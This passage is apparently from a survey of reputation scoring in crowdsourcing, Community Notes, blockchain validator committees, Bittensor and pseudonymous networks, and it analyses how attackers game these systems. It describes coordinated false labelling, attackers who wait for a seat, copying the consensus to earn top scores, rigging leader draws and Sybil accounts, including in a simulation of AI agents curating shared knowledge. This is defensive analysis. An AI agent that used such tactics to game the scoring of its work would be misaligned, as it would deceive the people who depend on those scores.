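The method overturns the majority on question 6 because A and B have better records on the other questions. It also rates A and B as nearly infallible after only six questions, which is too little evidence for such a high rating.

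The calculation also assumes that workers make their mistakes independently. If B copied everything from A, their two answers to question 6 provide only as much evidence as one. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) raises this problem for groups of AI agents that share a language model, since their judgements are not independent samples.

Full error rates handle some workers better than a single accuracy can. Someone who answers yes to everything has $e[\text{yes},\text{yes}]=e[\text{yes},\text{no}]=1$, so their answers multiply the likelihoods of yes and no by the same number and don't affect the estimated label. A worker who is almost always wrong becomes useful, because each of their answers counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

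### Penalising conflicts instead of modelling errors

A model of errors fails when workers behave in ways it does not cover. Jagabathula and colleagues give the examples of workers who answer the first few questions carefully and then guess, and people paid by an attacker to change a result. Their first paper on the subject, *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (2014), proposed scores that use only the pattern of disagreements among workers' answers and make no assumption about how dishonest workers behave.

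The reputation scores start from conflicts, which are questions that received both answers. Simply counting each worker's conflicts punishes honest workers who share questions with attackers. Suppose four honest workers each answer the same six questions correctly. One attacker answers only the first three questions and another only the last three, all incorrectly. Each honest worker is then in six conflicts and each attacker in only three.

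On a question with $d^+$ yes answers and $d^-$ no answers, the soft penalty is $1/d^+$ for each worker who said yes and $1/d^-$ for each who said no. A worker's score is their average penalty over the conflicts they took part in. In the example, the attackers score 1 and the honest workers 0.25. In the table of five workers, A and B score 0.29, E scores 0.39, and C and D score 0.51, the same order as in Dawid and Skene's method.

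Jagabathula and colleagues prove that a more accurate worker has a lower expected penalty if there are no attackers and honest workers are right more than half the time on average. They also consider attackers who always answer yes. In that case, honest workers have a lower expected penalty than the attackers only if $q\mu>1/2$, where $q$ is the share of honest workers and $\mu$ is their average accuracy. With 30% attackers, honest workers must therefore be right more than 71% of the time on average.

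A second condition is that yes can't be too common among the true answers, since a worker who always says yes would then often be right. If 30% of workers are attackers, honest workers are 90% accurate and each question gets five answers, their formula implies that the soft penalty ranks honest workers first only while fewer than about 70% of the true answers are yes. This matters for jobs such as screening medical images, where nearly all the images may be harmless.

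### Attackers who coordinate

Attackers can beat the soft penalty even when they are only a fifth of the workers. Suppose there are 100 questions, and 20 honest workers each answer 15 of them, all correctly, so that every question gets three correct answers. Five attackers answer all 100 wrongly, so they outnumber the honest workers five to three on every question. Each honest worker gets a penalty of 1/3 and each attacker 1/5. Majority voting gets all 100 answers wrong, and so does Dawid and Skene's method when it starts from the majority.

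The hard penalty compares workloads across all the questions. For each conflict it charges one full point to a single worker who said yes and one to a single worker who said no. It chooses these workers so that the points are spread as evenly as possible, by minimising

$$\sum_w \frac{d_w(d_w+1)}{2}$$

where $d_w$ is the number of points that worker $w$ receives, and this total is the worker's score. In the example, 100 points fall on the five attackers, or 20 each, and 100 points fall on the 20 honest workers, or five each. The honest workers now rank first. Accepting, on each question, the answer whose charged worker has fewer points gets all 100 right.

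The hard penalty needs workers to answer different numbers of questions. When the five workers in the earlier table all answer the same six questions, it divides 12 points among them, and which workers get three points and which get two is arbitrary.

No method can stop coordinated attackers completely. If one honest worker and one attacker always give opposite answers, the labels don't reveal who is honest. Jagabathula and colleagues extend this to $k$ attackers who imitate $k$ honest workers. They consider the largest set of questions for which a single group of at most $k$ workers gave all the honest answers. For some set of true answers, any method that treats all workers alike and all questions alike will get at least half of that set wrong. For example, if the same three honest workers answered all 100 questions, three attackers could make such a method get 50 wrong. Spreading the questions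 over more people makes the attack much harder.

The hard penalty also has a proven upper limit on the number of wrong answers when honest workers never make mistakes. In the example with five attackers, at most 50 of the 100 answers can be wrong whatever the attackers do, and at most 25 if no more than one attacker ever answers correctly. These limits are loose, but majority voting has no comparable guarantee.

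### What filtering does on real labels

The 2017 paper tested both penalties on labels from real workers. The researchers removed the worst-scoring worker, recalculated the penalties and repeated this up to ten times. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers. "EM" is a version of Dawid and Skene's method for yes-or-no questions.

| Task | Majority | Majority, soft penalty | Majority, hard penalty | EM | EM, soft penalty | EM, hard penalty |
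|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 91.9 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| Which event came first? | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Is a document relevant? (set 1) | 74.3 | 75.4 | 80.5 | 70.2 | 76.8 | 81.2 |
| Is a document relevant? (set 2) | 64.2 | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.1 | 68.6 |
| Is a tweet positive? | 69.6 | 69.8 | 73.3 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 71.7 |

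The gains are small on easy tasks and large on one of the document sets. These are best-case results, because the researchers reported whichever number of removals worked best for each cell, and a requester without the true answers cannot make that choice. Across all the numbers of removals they tried, filtering matched or improved the original accuracy in 66% of cases with the soft penalty and 70% with the hard one.

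The filter removed some workers who gave the same answer almost every time, some whose answers were unrelated to the truth, and others who were accurate on only one kind of tweet. Jagabathula and colleagues suggest that these last workers may have defined a positive tweet differently. The filter therefore probably removed some honest people with unusual judgement, much as filters in federated learning remove hospitals with unusual patients.

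Filtering out workers can also make results worse. In a 2014 simulation with 100 workers, about 30 of them attackers, a filter removed the 15 workers with the highest penalties. When the attackers always answered wrongly and had answered many questions, only 59% of those removed were attackers, and expectation-maximization (EM) then made 49% more mistakes than it had without the filter. EM had been reversing the attackers' wrong answers, and the filter removed some of the information it got from them.

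### Rating the raters on Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, is a large working system that scores people by agreement. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe the algorithm, which predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

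$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place raters and notes on one axis of opinion, so their product is positive when a rater and a note lean the same way. The algorithm fits these numbers to the ratings and publishes a note if $i_n>0.4$ and $|f_n|<0.5$. A note that only one side rates as helpful gets a large $|f_n|$ instead of a large $i_n$, so it stays unpublished.

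The system then scores the raters. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* defines a rater's score as

$$\frac{s-10h}{t}$$

where $t$ is the number of valid ratings and $s$ is the number of those that matched the note's final status. $h$ counts the times the rater called a note helpful that others strongly marked as harassing or abusive. A rater needs at least ten ratings and a score of at least 0.66. The algorithm drops everyone else's ratings and scores the notes a second time. One abusive note marked as helpful cancels ten matches, so even a rater whose valid ratings all match needs 30 of them to stay above the cut-off.

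A rating is valid only if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note received its first status, and if the note ended up as helpful or not helpful. This stops people from raising their scores by copying known outcomes. But late ratings still help to decide a note's status, so a group can vote against a published note without affecting its members' record of matching ratings. Columbia Journalism Review found Telegram users organising in a similar way to push published notes back to "Needs More Ratings", which hides them from the public.

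Truong and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated ratings, because the truly helpful notes are known only in a simulation. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish 1.3% of the helpful notes. They then ran a larger simulation that followed the pattern of real ratings, with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, of which the average rater saw 171. In this simulation, 30% to 40% of helpful notes went unpublished, although every rater was honest and nobody was polarised. Sparse ratings may not explain the whole rise, since the quality of the notes also varied more than in the first simulation. When raters differed greatly in leniency, more than 80% of helpful notes went unpublished.

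Next, the researchers added bad raters, who marked down helpful notes and rated the others honestly. The filter removed most of them while they made up less than about 10% of raters. At about 12%, it stopped working because the bad raters had changed the outcomes to match their own ratings, and only unhelpful notes were published. Such a small minority was probably enough because a note must be rated well above average to be published, and a modest number of low ratings can bring it below the threshold.

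Bad raters who targeted only notes leaning one way had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress every helpful note on that side. The publication rate for the targeted notes fell from around 20% to around 1%, while notes on the other side were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate one side's notes, bad raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes while making up as little as 5% of all raters.

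The simulated attackers knew the true helpfulness of every note, which real attackers would not. Real ones would make mistakes and might need more raters, but with enough to control the outcome, they would defeat the filter in the same way. Facebook and TikTok use the same core algorithm, so the problem extends beyond X.

Johnson's simulation gives more favourable results. A hundred AI agents of seven types voted on which items to accept into a shared store of knowledge, and an agent gained reputation when its vote matched the final decision. The full system also hid votes until every agent had voted. Of the items it accepted, 82.6% were good under moderate adversity and 80.7% under severe adversity, compared with 79.1% and 74.0% for simple majority voting. Weighting by reputation contributed 3.2 and 6.9 percentage points, but hiding the votes contributed more than 8 in both cases. Keeping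 judgements independent may therefore help more than scoring them afterwards.

### The worker who is right when most are wrong

When an expert correctly disagrees with the other workers on a question, the expert's answer looks the same as a bad worker's. Under the soft penalty, an expert who answers correctly against four wrong answers loses 1 point, while the others lose 0.25 each. Community Notes drops raters from the second round if more than about a third of their valid ratings disagree with the final outcome, even if those ratings are right, so the next consensus includes fewer dissenters.

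A good record on other questions can protect the expert, as it protected A and B, but a lone expert needs a very good one. If four workers who are each 80% accurate all disagree with the expert, their labels give odds of $4^4=256$ to 1 in favor of their answer. Dawid and Skene's method would then accept the expert's answer only if it had estimated the expert's accuracy at more than 99.6%. Those odds are much too high if the four share a misconception, but this cannot be detected from the labels alone.

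Paying people for agreement has the same weakness. In *FaRM*, Moti, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2019) object to schemes that compare each report with that of one randomly chosen person, because an honest worker may be compared with a liar. They instead score each report by how many people gave the same one. If everybody sees the same thing and everyone else tells the truth, telling the truth earns the highest score. But if nine of ten people give the same false report, the tenth scores 1 for telling the truth and 10 for repeating the false report.

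### Questions with known answers

Requesters can avoid the circularity by mixing in questions whose answers they already know, often called gold questions. Answering these correctly raises the expert's score, however many people disagree. In the example with 100 questions, a requester who knew ten of the answers could identify the five attackers, who would get all ten wrong. Dawid and Skene's method can also use gold questions by fixing their probabilities at 0 or 1 and estimating the rest as before.

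Workers must not be able to tell which questions the requester already knows the answers to. Some workers answer the first few questions carefully and then guess, so the requester has to spread the known questions through the job instead of only testing workers at the start. *Internet Computing* (2016) describes a related approach based on auditing, in which a coordinator sends each task to the workers with the best reputations and checks the answers with some probability. The coordinator updates workers' reputations for truthfulness only after a check, so agreeing with the majority never raises them.

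Testing workers on questions with known answers costs money and uses up work that could have produced new labels. With 20 known questions and a pass mark of 14, a requester would wrongly reject 9% of workers who are 80% accurate and accept 6% of those who guess. But in one of the document sets above, the average worker answered only 30 questions, so 20 known ones would take up two thirds of the job. The requester can't always spread the cost over later jobs, because workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk come and go too quickly for anyone to track them, according to *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (2018).

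## Choosing validators by score

A requester who knows some of the answers can check crowd workers directly. A network with no requester has to choose its checkers from among the reporters, and the reputation score is an obvious way to do so. Having every reporter check would be slow. In the bandit system of Xu and Klabjan, each validator takes a turn as commander and proposes a set of reports to accept. The others forward the signed proposal to one another, which exposes a commander who sent different versions to different validators. If they forward each proposal only once, 15 validators exchange 2,940 messages in a round, while seven exchange 252.

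A reporter can send a false number, but a robust consensus limits the harm. A validator handles everyone else's numbers, so it can admit false reports and reject true ones. Where validators also keep the scores, they can mark down honest rivals, which keeps them off the next committee. Validators can also block agreement. In Xu and Klabjan's system, a round succeeds only if more than half of the validators back the set of reports that the honest validators hold. Otherwise the block (the round's entry on the blockchain) fails and nobody receives a reward, even for pulling a good arm.

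### How many seats are safe

Xu and Klabjan rank all participants by score and appoint the top $N$ as validators. $N$ can be any number from $H$ to $2H-1$, where $H$ is the number of honest participants. If every honest participant outranks every dishonest one, honest participants fill the first $H$ seats and dishonest ones the other $N-H$. The honest hold a majority when

$$H>N-H,\quad\text{that is,}\quad N<2H$$

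so $2H-1$ is the largest safe committee. The majority does not depend on the lower limit, since a committee smaller than $H$ would be entirely honest. The limit just gives every honest participant a seat.

For example, if six of 15 participants are honest, five are estimate attackers and four are protocol attackers, the rule allows six to 11 seats. With 11 seats, the honest participants hold six and the attackers five. With 12 there is a tie, and if all 15 serve, the honest participants hold only 40% of the seats. Some voting protocols need more than two thirds of the votes instead of more than half, so the condition becomes $N<3H/2$, which allows at most eight seats here.

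Applying the rule requires knowing $H$, the number of honest participants, which Xu and Klabjan's algorithm takes as an input. In practice nobody knows this number, but a safe lower estimate is enough, because underestimating $H$ preserves the honest majority and overestimating it may not. A designer who believes that eight of the 15 are honest may appoint all 15 and lose the majority, while one who believes that only four are honest appoints at most seven, six of them honest. Xu and Klabjan's assumptions allow up to six attackers of each kind among 15 participants, which guarantees only three honest ones, enough for a committee of five.

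Another version of their system requires even more information. It picks commanders at random, with one probability for honest participants and another for malicious ones, but has no list of which participants are malicious.

All this assumes a perfect ranking, and small lies or unusual data can easily spoil one. Suppose attackers take $k$ of the seats that honest participants would have held. The honest keep their majority if $H-k>N/2$, or

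$$k<H-\frac N2$$

With 11 seats the right-hand side is 0.5, so displacing one honest participant is enough to end the honest majority. With six seats it is 3, so the honest majority survives two displacements. The margin is widest at $N=H$, the smallest committee the rule allows.

### The attacker who waits

A small committee defends poorly against protocol attackers, because the attackers rank among the honest participants until they get a chance to vote.

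In the example, the five estimate attackers rank last, and the other ten participants have scores too similar to tell apart. If those ten are ordered at random, the four protocol attackers may take several of the top places. The table shows that risk alongside the margin.

| Seats | Displaced honest participants that the majority survives | Chance of no honest majority if the four protocol attackers wait |
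|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 45% |
| 7 | 2 | 17% |
| 8 | 1 | 33% |
| 9 | 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 11 | 0 | 0% |

Four protocol attackers can't fill half the seats on a committee of nine or more, so the committee is safe from them as long as no estimate attacker gets a seat ahead of an honest participant. Smaller committees tolerate more ranking errors but fewer waiting attackers. No size tolerates both, because on a committee of nine, four protocol attackers and one misranked estimate attacker leave only four seats for honest participants.

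If estimate attackers lie only about rewards and vote honestly, as the paper's division of roles implies, any committee of nine works. At most four of its members would disrupt the vote. But a participant willing to fake its rewards has no obvious reason to vote honestly, and the paper's pseudocode lets every malicious validator choose its set of reports arbitrarily.

Xu and Klabjan's proof leaves out an attacker who is serving for the first time. Past offences also don't affect their score for long, because the score for a round uses only the estimate and the vote sent in that round. An attacker who disrupts round 100 ranks low for round 101, does not serve, and so casts no vote that could count against it. By round 102 its score is as good as an honest participant's. If attackers can disrupt every second round, honest participants lose half their rewards, and their regret grows linearly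 with time rather than at the logarithmic rate stated in the theorem.

The obvious fix is to permanently bar anyone who signs two conflicting messages from serving. The four attackers could then spoil only one round of a six-seat committee, because spoiling a round takes three of them and would leave only one. Losing one round in a million is trivial in a bandit problem, but it could matter a great deal if that round approved a model that a hospital was about to use.

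Attackers with a majority can avoid even this ban by all signing the same false set of reports, which produces no conflicting signatures. The published penalty depends on a validator's distance from the agreed value. Since the attackers now determine that value, the penalty falls on the honest validators who voted differently.

The blocks record every participant's estimate, so anyone could recompute the trimmed mean and see that the result was wrong. But the smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain) approves any block whose estimate is at most 2, although the average rewards are never above 1. The contract would have to recompute the trimmed mean itself to catch the attackers.

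### Can the scoring rule stay secret?

Xu and Klabjan argue that participants cannot manipulate their reputations because they do not know the rule that a smart contract uses to calculate them. This seems doubtful, because the computers that maintain a blockchain run its smart contracts and so need the code. In this system, the validators are participants, and some of them may be attackers. Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work, publishes the code that calculates each validator's reward in *Yuma Consensus*.

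A designer could hide the scoring formula from everyone by running the scoring inside a secure computation. Xu and Klabjan use this technique to hide how often participants pull each arm, but they do not propose it for the score. Even with the formula hidden, the blocks would show everyone's estimates and the agreed value, and the list of validators would show who scored well. A patient attacker could work out from these that scores depend on closeness to the consensus.

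An attacker does not need to know the formula to score well. If the score falls as the gap between a report and the consensus grows, the best report is the consensus, which the system sends to every participant after each round. In the version with reputation, the consensus in round $t$ is a running average that gives new information a weight of only $1/t$, so with rewards between 0 and 1, it moves by at most 0.0001 in round 10,000. A participant who repeats the previous consensus therefore has almost no gap, while honest participants who report their own estimates have the usual random errors.

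If all four protocol attackers did this, they would take the top four seats. Honest participants would hold two seats out of six, three out of seven or four out of eight, so the outcomes that the table gives as chances would become certain. A copier also never has to pull a bad arm to learn about it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that hiding a filter from attackers gave almost no protection in federated learning, and a score based on agreement is even easier to work out.

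### Electing one leader

Some systems use reputation to choose a single leader instead of a committee. In *A Decentralized Federated Learning using Reputation* (2024), Chakraborty and Boudguiga described a design in which clients take turns doing the server's job. They preferred reputation to stake, the money a participant puts at risk, because a malicious client with enough money could buy the leadership.

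1. Every client starts with a reputation of 1 and posts its encrypted update on a public bulletin.
2. The leader computes a trimmed mean without decrypting the updates.
3. The leader sorts clients into four bands by distance from that mean, and changes their reputations by +2, +1, −1 or −2.
4. The leader draws the next leader at random from the clients who share the highest reputation.
5. The outgoing leader's reputation goes back to 1, so that nobody can stay in power.

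The leader both scores the candidates and runs the election, so Chakraborty and Boudguiga require it to attach cryptographic proofs that it did the calculations correctly. A client who suspects that the leader unfairly lowered its score can publish its own update, and the others then recompute the change in score. If the client is right, everyone stops the protocol and bans the leader. The client gives up the privacy of that update, which a hospital might be unwilling to do.

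Reputation alone would offer little protection here, because an attacker needs only one seat. In the example, a leader drawn from the ten participants who look honest would be a protocol attacker 40% of the time. The proofs provide most of the security, because even a malicious leader must aggregate correctly or be excluded. It can still stall, but the clients then wait for a time limit, ban it and hold another election.

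The draw picks a winner by applying a fixed, public shuffle to the sum of random numbers that the clients post. If the numbers are visible as they arrive, the last client to post can rig the draw by trying different values until an ally would win, which takes about ten tries with ten candidates. Clients could prevent this by posting sealed numbers and opening them together. Chakraborty and Boudguiga describe their scheme as theoretical and still in progress, and have not tested it.

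### Reputation as one factor among several

Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, tested reputation-based selection on 1,000 machines across three cloud providers. Their system has no central server, so the machine that starts a round chooses the others who will train. It gives each candidate the score

$$s=0.4\,\text{capability}+0.2\,(1-\text{load})+0.1\,(1-\text{delay})+0.3\,r$$

where $r$ is the candidate's reputation. After each round, at least three evaluators test each machine's update on separate parts of a public set of images and vote on whether it improved the model. The reputation is roughly the share of good outcomes, with recent rounds counting for more. The ten machines with the highest reputations take turns leading the vote on whether to accept the new model, and each vote counts in proportion to the voter's reputation.

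In the main selection test, the system picked 100 trainers from 200 candidates. A fifth of the candidates were unreliable and sent wrong updates 40% of the time. A round succeeded if it finished on time, collected enough updates, was approved and did not make the model worse. With the full score, 91.9% of rounds succeeded, compared with 71.8% with random selection. Picking by capability alone gave about 83%, so reputation probably added around nine points and good hardware most of the rest. Jia and colleagues report single runs, but a difference of 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

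With a weight of 0.3 on reputation, an unreliable machine can still make up for a low reputation with high capability. Jia and colleagues report that honest machines end up with reputations above 0.85 and unreliable ones below 0.40. The 0.45 gap between those thresholds adds only 0.135 to an honest machine's score, which an unreliable machine can match with a capability rating 0.34 higher. Success fell when they tried larger weights, which they attribute to newcomers being penalised too heavily.

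The reported reputations are hard to reconcile with the set-up. A machine that sends a good update 60% of the time should have a reputation near 0.6 under the formula. A value below 0.40 suggests that the unreliable machines failed more often than described or that the evaluators often rejected good updates. Either way, the gap between the groups would be narrower for attackers who fail only occasionally.

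These attackers misbehaved at a constant rate and did not try to win seats. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that "reputation farming", in which an attacker first builds up a good reputation, would take longer to detect. Their formula keeps 95% of the old evidence each round, and machines lose their vote when their reputation falls to 0.3, so a machine with a perfect record keeps its vote until its 24th bad round in a row.

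The reputation measures how well a machine trains, but the system uses it to decide whose vote counts. A machine can train honestly and vote dishonestly without lowering its reputation, unless it votes too much like its accomplices. The system penalises machines whose votes are statistically correlated, which risks penalising honest voters too, because they judge the same model and usually agree. In the deployment, pairs of evaluators agreed 82% of the time. Xu and Klabjan's score does have a separate penalty for bad votes, but it comes too late.

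### When agreement earns influence

Bittensor's rewards similarly link agreement to influence, though the network does not elect its validators by reputation. The network consists of subnets, each a market for one kind of AI work, such as answering prompts or storing data. Miners do the work and validators rate it. Each validator's influence depends on its stake in the network's currency, TAO. Other holders can delegate their stake to a validator and share its earnings, so a validator with high returns tends to gain influence.

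The network combines ratings with a rule called Yuma Consensus. If validator $i$ has a share $S_i$ of the stake and gives miner $j$ the rating $W_{ij}$, the consensus rating is the highest $w$ that validators with at least half the stake support:

$$\overline W_j=\max\Big\{w:\sum_{i:\,W_{ij}\ge w}S_i\ge 0.5\Big\}$$

Suppose validators with 40% of the stake rate a miner 0.2, those with 35% rate it 0.3 and those with 25% rate it 0.6. Validators with 60% of the stake support at least 0.3, so the consensus is 0.3, and the network lowers the 0.6 ratings to 0.3. Validators earn most by rating miners at the consensus, because higher ratings gain nothing and may reduce their reward, while lower ones give them a smaller share of what the miner brings in.

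Bittensor states that the rule works only if honest validators hold most of the stake. Its simulations show that disagreement among honest validators makes cheating easier. To keep 60% of the stake, honest participants had to do 60% of the useful work when validators on the same side gave identical ratings, but 73% when those ratings varied by 40% of their average.

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) examined how much of the stake a few participants control. They work for FLock.io, a company with its own decentralised AI platform, so they have an interest in the results. Their data cover 64 subnets and 121,567 wallets from March 2023 to February 12, 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held 51% of the stake.

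A validator's wallet can include stake delegated by many people, so the figures do not show that a few people own the network. But the validator casts the vote, and very few validators are enough to form a majority. An upgrade the day after the data end changed how the network values its subnets, so the concentration may be different now. Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts at the 88th percentile, which in their tests increased the number of wallets that would have to collude.

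They also report that validators' rewards correlate more strongly with their stake (0.80 to 0.95) than with their agreement with consensus (about 0.50), and conclude that the network underpays quality. The numbers do not support this well. The network pays validators in proportion to stake by design, so the first correlation is bound to be high, and reward per unit of stake would be a better measure. For miners, the correlation between "trust" and reward was only 0.10 to 0.30. But Bittensor defines a miner's trust as the share of its ratings that remains after the network cuts them down to the consensus, so a miner that every validator rates as poor has perfect trust but deserves little reward.

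### Copying other validators' ratings

Rating miners costs money, and validators' ratings used to be public as soon as they submitted them. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), by the network's developer Opentensor, reports that some validators did no rating of their own, copied other validators' ratings and earned as much as honest validators or more. The paper explains this with a simplified model of a single round, in which a validator's reward rises with its rating of a miner until the rating reaches the consensus. Anything above that is wasted, so the most profitable rating to report is the consensus itself.

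A copier can calculate the stake-weighted median from the public ratings and submit that. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large copiers did this and earned more per unit of stake than any single honest validator, because the median avoids the individual mistakes that make each honest validator differ slightly from the others. These higher returns could attract more delegated stake. *Weight Copying*, from the network data site Taostats, adds that new validators are tempted to copy because they need good returns before anyone will delegate to them. Some subnets have responded by blocking copiers from their data.

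If copying spreads, a few validators do all the rating and the rest repeat their ratings. The consensus then seems to have wide support but depends on very few judgements. Lui and Sun suggest discouraging copying by paying validators more for agreement, but this would encourage it, because copiers agree the most.

Opentensor's remedy is commit-reveal, in which a validator submits a scrambled version of its ratings, mixed with a random number, and reveals the originals later. Without the random number, identical ratings would produce identical scrambled versions, and a copier could recognise a set it had seen before. Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates the launch of the third version to December 2024. In the current design, the network encrypts the ratings and decrypts them automatically after a set delay, so copiers can see only old ratings.

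Opentensor proves that this can work in an example where miners' performance switches at random between two states, so last round's consensus is wrong half the time. If a wrong report costs the copier more than $\epsilon$, copying loses more than $\epsilon/2$ per round on average, and honest rating earns more as long as it costs less than $\epsilon/2$. The proof considers one round at a time and relies on an example that favors the remedy.

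A lower return may not drive copiers out. By default, validators keep 18% of what their delegators earn, so a copier who instead delegated its stake to an honest validator would earn only 82% of what that validator does. Copying is the better choice as long as it earns more than that. In TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*, the staking company TrustedStake claims that copiers and other validators now earn almost the same returns. The company was promoting its own service, and equal returns would still favour the copier, who saves the cost of rating.

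Delay also does nothing if miners' performance stays the same, because old ratings are as good as new ones. Bittensor concedes that in this case "nothing can prevent weight copying" and advises subnet owners to set tasks on which miners have to keep improving. That advice can't be applied to Xu and Klabjan's bandit problem because its arms have fixed average rewards. An old consensus therefore stays accurate, and a participant who copies it can keep a top score for the rest of the run.

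## Admitting new reporters and stopping false identities

Where anyone may join, the coordinator can't tell who is behind each account, which allows two attacks. In whitewashing, a reporter with a bad score leaves and returns under a new name. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many accounts at once to gain weight. A participant who can earn a top score by copying the consensus can do the same with twenty accounts. The effectiveness of both attacks depends largely on a new account's starting score.

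### What the starting score decides

Suppose the seven honest reporters in the running example have each earned a full score of 1, and new accounts start at 0.5. If an attacker opens ten accounts that all report 0.80, together they have the weight of five fully trusted reporters, and the score-weighted average moves from 0.50 to 0.625. With five more such accounts, the attacker holds over half of the total weight, and the weighted median becomes 0.80.

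The same starting score protects a cheat who uses one account at a time. Under an exponential average with a memory of 0.9, the score of a trusted reporter who turns dishonest falls from 1 to 0.48 after seven bad rounds. The reporter can then open a new account, and another after every further lie, so that each of these lies gets a newcomer's weight of 0.5.

The table compares four starting scores, again with a memory of 0.9.

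| Starting score | Weight of ten new accounts | Weighted average if they report 0.80 | New accounts needed to outweigh the seven | Good rounds before an honest newcomer reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.625 | 15 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.538 | 71 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.504 | 701 | 22 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | no number is enough | 22 |

A low starting score raises the number of accounts an attacker needs, but this gives little protection if accounts are free. A starting score of zero gives new accounts no weight, including those of honest newcomers, who may hold data that nobody else has. In the last column, their wait is only six rounds longer than with a starting score of 0.5, but that assumes the coordinator also scores reports it does not use. If it scores only the reporters it picks, and picks them by score, a newcomer starting at zero never gets a chance to raise its score.

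An attacker can wait too. Eight accounts that report honestly or copy the consensus for 22 rounds each reach a reputation score of 0.9, and together they outweigh the seven.

### Why newcomers have to pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) works out how much cooperation can survive when people can change names for free. In its model, players meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who defect get 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each period a share $\alpha$ of the players leaves for good and as many newcomers arrive, so a player stays for $1/\alpha$ periods on average. Everyone can look up the history of every name.

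If players keep their names, they can easily sustain cooperation by cooperating with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous period. If they can change names freely, a cheater can take a new name and escape the penalty. The group could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single defection, but then one malicious player or one typing error would end all cooperation.

Making newcomers pay dues works better. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player defects with probability $q$. A cheat gains 1 by defecting, but has to return as a newcomer and pay the dues again. In its first period a newcomer meets an established player with probability $1-\alpha$, which costs it $2q$ on average. It also misses the $\alpha q$ that an established player expects to gain from newcomers. The total disadvantage is $q(2-\alpha)$, and since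 the cheat is still there next period with probability $1-\alpha$, the dues deter cheating if

$$(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)\,q\ge 1$$

For players who stay ten periods on average, $q$ must be at least 0.58. A newcomer then expects to lose 0.05 in its first period, whereas it would earn 1 in a group that trusted it. Each time an established player defects against a newcomer, the pair earns 1 in total instead of 2, so the dues reduce the group's total payoff by $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ of what full cooperation would bring, or 5.3% here.

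Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better than distrusting newcomers once players make occasional mistakes and the population is large enough for somebody to make one in almost every period. This distrust is therefore a lasting drawback of letting players change names freely, whatever convention they adopt. They add that the least wasteful arrangements transfer what newcomers lose to established players. Slow starts, in which newcomers play for low stakes until they have a reputation, waste more. A low starting score seems wasteful in the same way, because ignoring a newcomer's report benefits nobody and deprives the coordinator of the information in it.

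Entry fees avoid that waste because they only transfer money, but they deter people unequally. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, players stay ten periods on average, and the rich care about money a hundred times less than the poor. The fee must be about 111 to stop the rich from cheating and re-registering, but a poor player's whole stay is worth only 10, so the poor never join.

Their preferred solution is to allow each person only one name per community. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and certifies the name with a blind signature, a cryptographic method that lets it sign the name without seeing it, so nobody can connect the name to the person. Players who use such a name commit themselves to their record, and everybody distrusts players who don't. In the model, this restores full cooperation, apart from mistakes. It would also stop most Sybil attacks, although an attacker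 could still borrow friends' identities. A consortium of hospitals could easily run such a scheme, but it is much harder for a network that trains models with anonymous volunteers, because no intermediary knows who the applicants are.

### Scores that treat all accounts alike

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied networks in which participants rate one another. They proved that no reputation function resists false identities if it is symmetric, meaning that scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the participants are.

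Suppose an attacker uses false accounts to copy the whole network, including every participant and every rating. A symmetric reputation function must give each copied account the same score as the original, so one of the attacker's accounts ties with the most trusted participant.

The theorem concerns ratings, but scores based on gaps have the same weakness. The attacker can open seven accounts that report 0.76, 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.84, which are the honest reports shifted up by 0.30. The coordinator then sees two groups of the same size and spread, and it cannot tell which is honest without clean data.

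Asymmetric functions avoid such ties by starting from one particular member, usually one the scorer already trusts. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which functions based on paths or flows of trust from that member resist false identities. In maximum flow, a simple example, each rating is like a pipe whose width is the amount of trust, and a participant's score is the most that can flow to it from the trusted member. If the pipes from honest members to the attacker have a total width of 3, the attacker can open a thousand accounts and rate them as highly as it likes, but none will score above 3, because any trust that reaches them must pass through those pipes.

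Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, say this protection is too weak. Cheng and Friedman ask whether one false account can score higher than the attacker could alone, or overtake someone the attacker could not, whereas Stannat and colleagues add up the scores of all the attacker's accounts. Under maximum flow, each of the thousand accounts can score 3, for a total of 3,000. In a network where members do jobs for those with good scores, the attacker can get jobs done through every account. A coordinator that weighted a thousand reports by these scores would have the same problem, which it could solve by computing one flow to all the accounts together, so that they share the 3 units.

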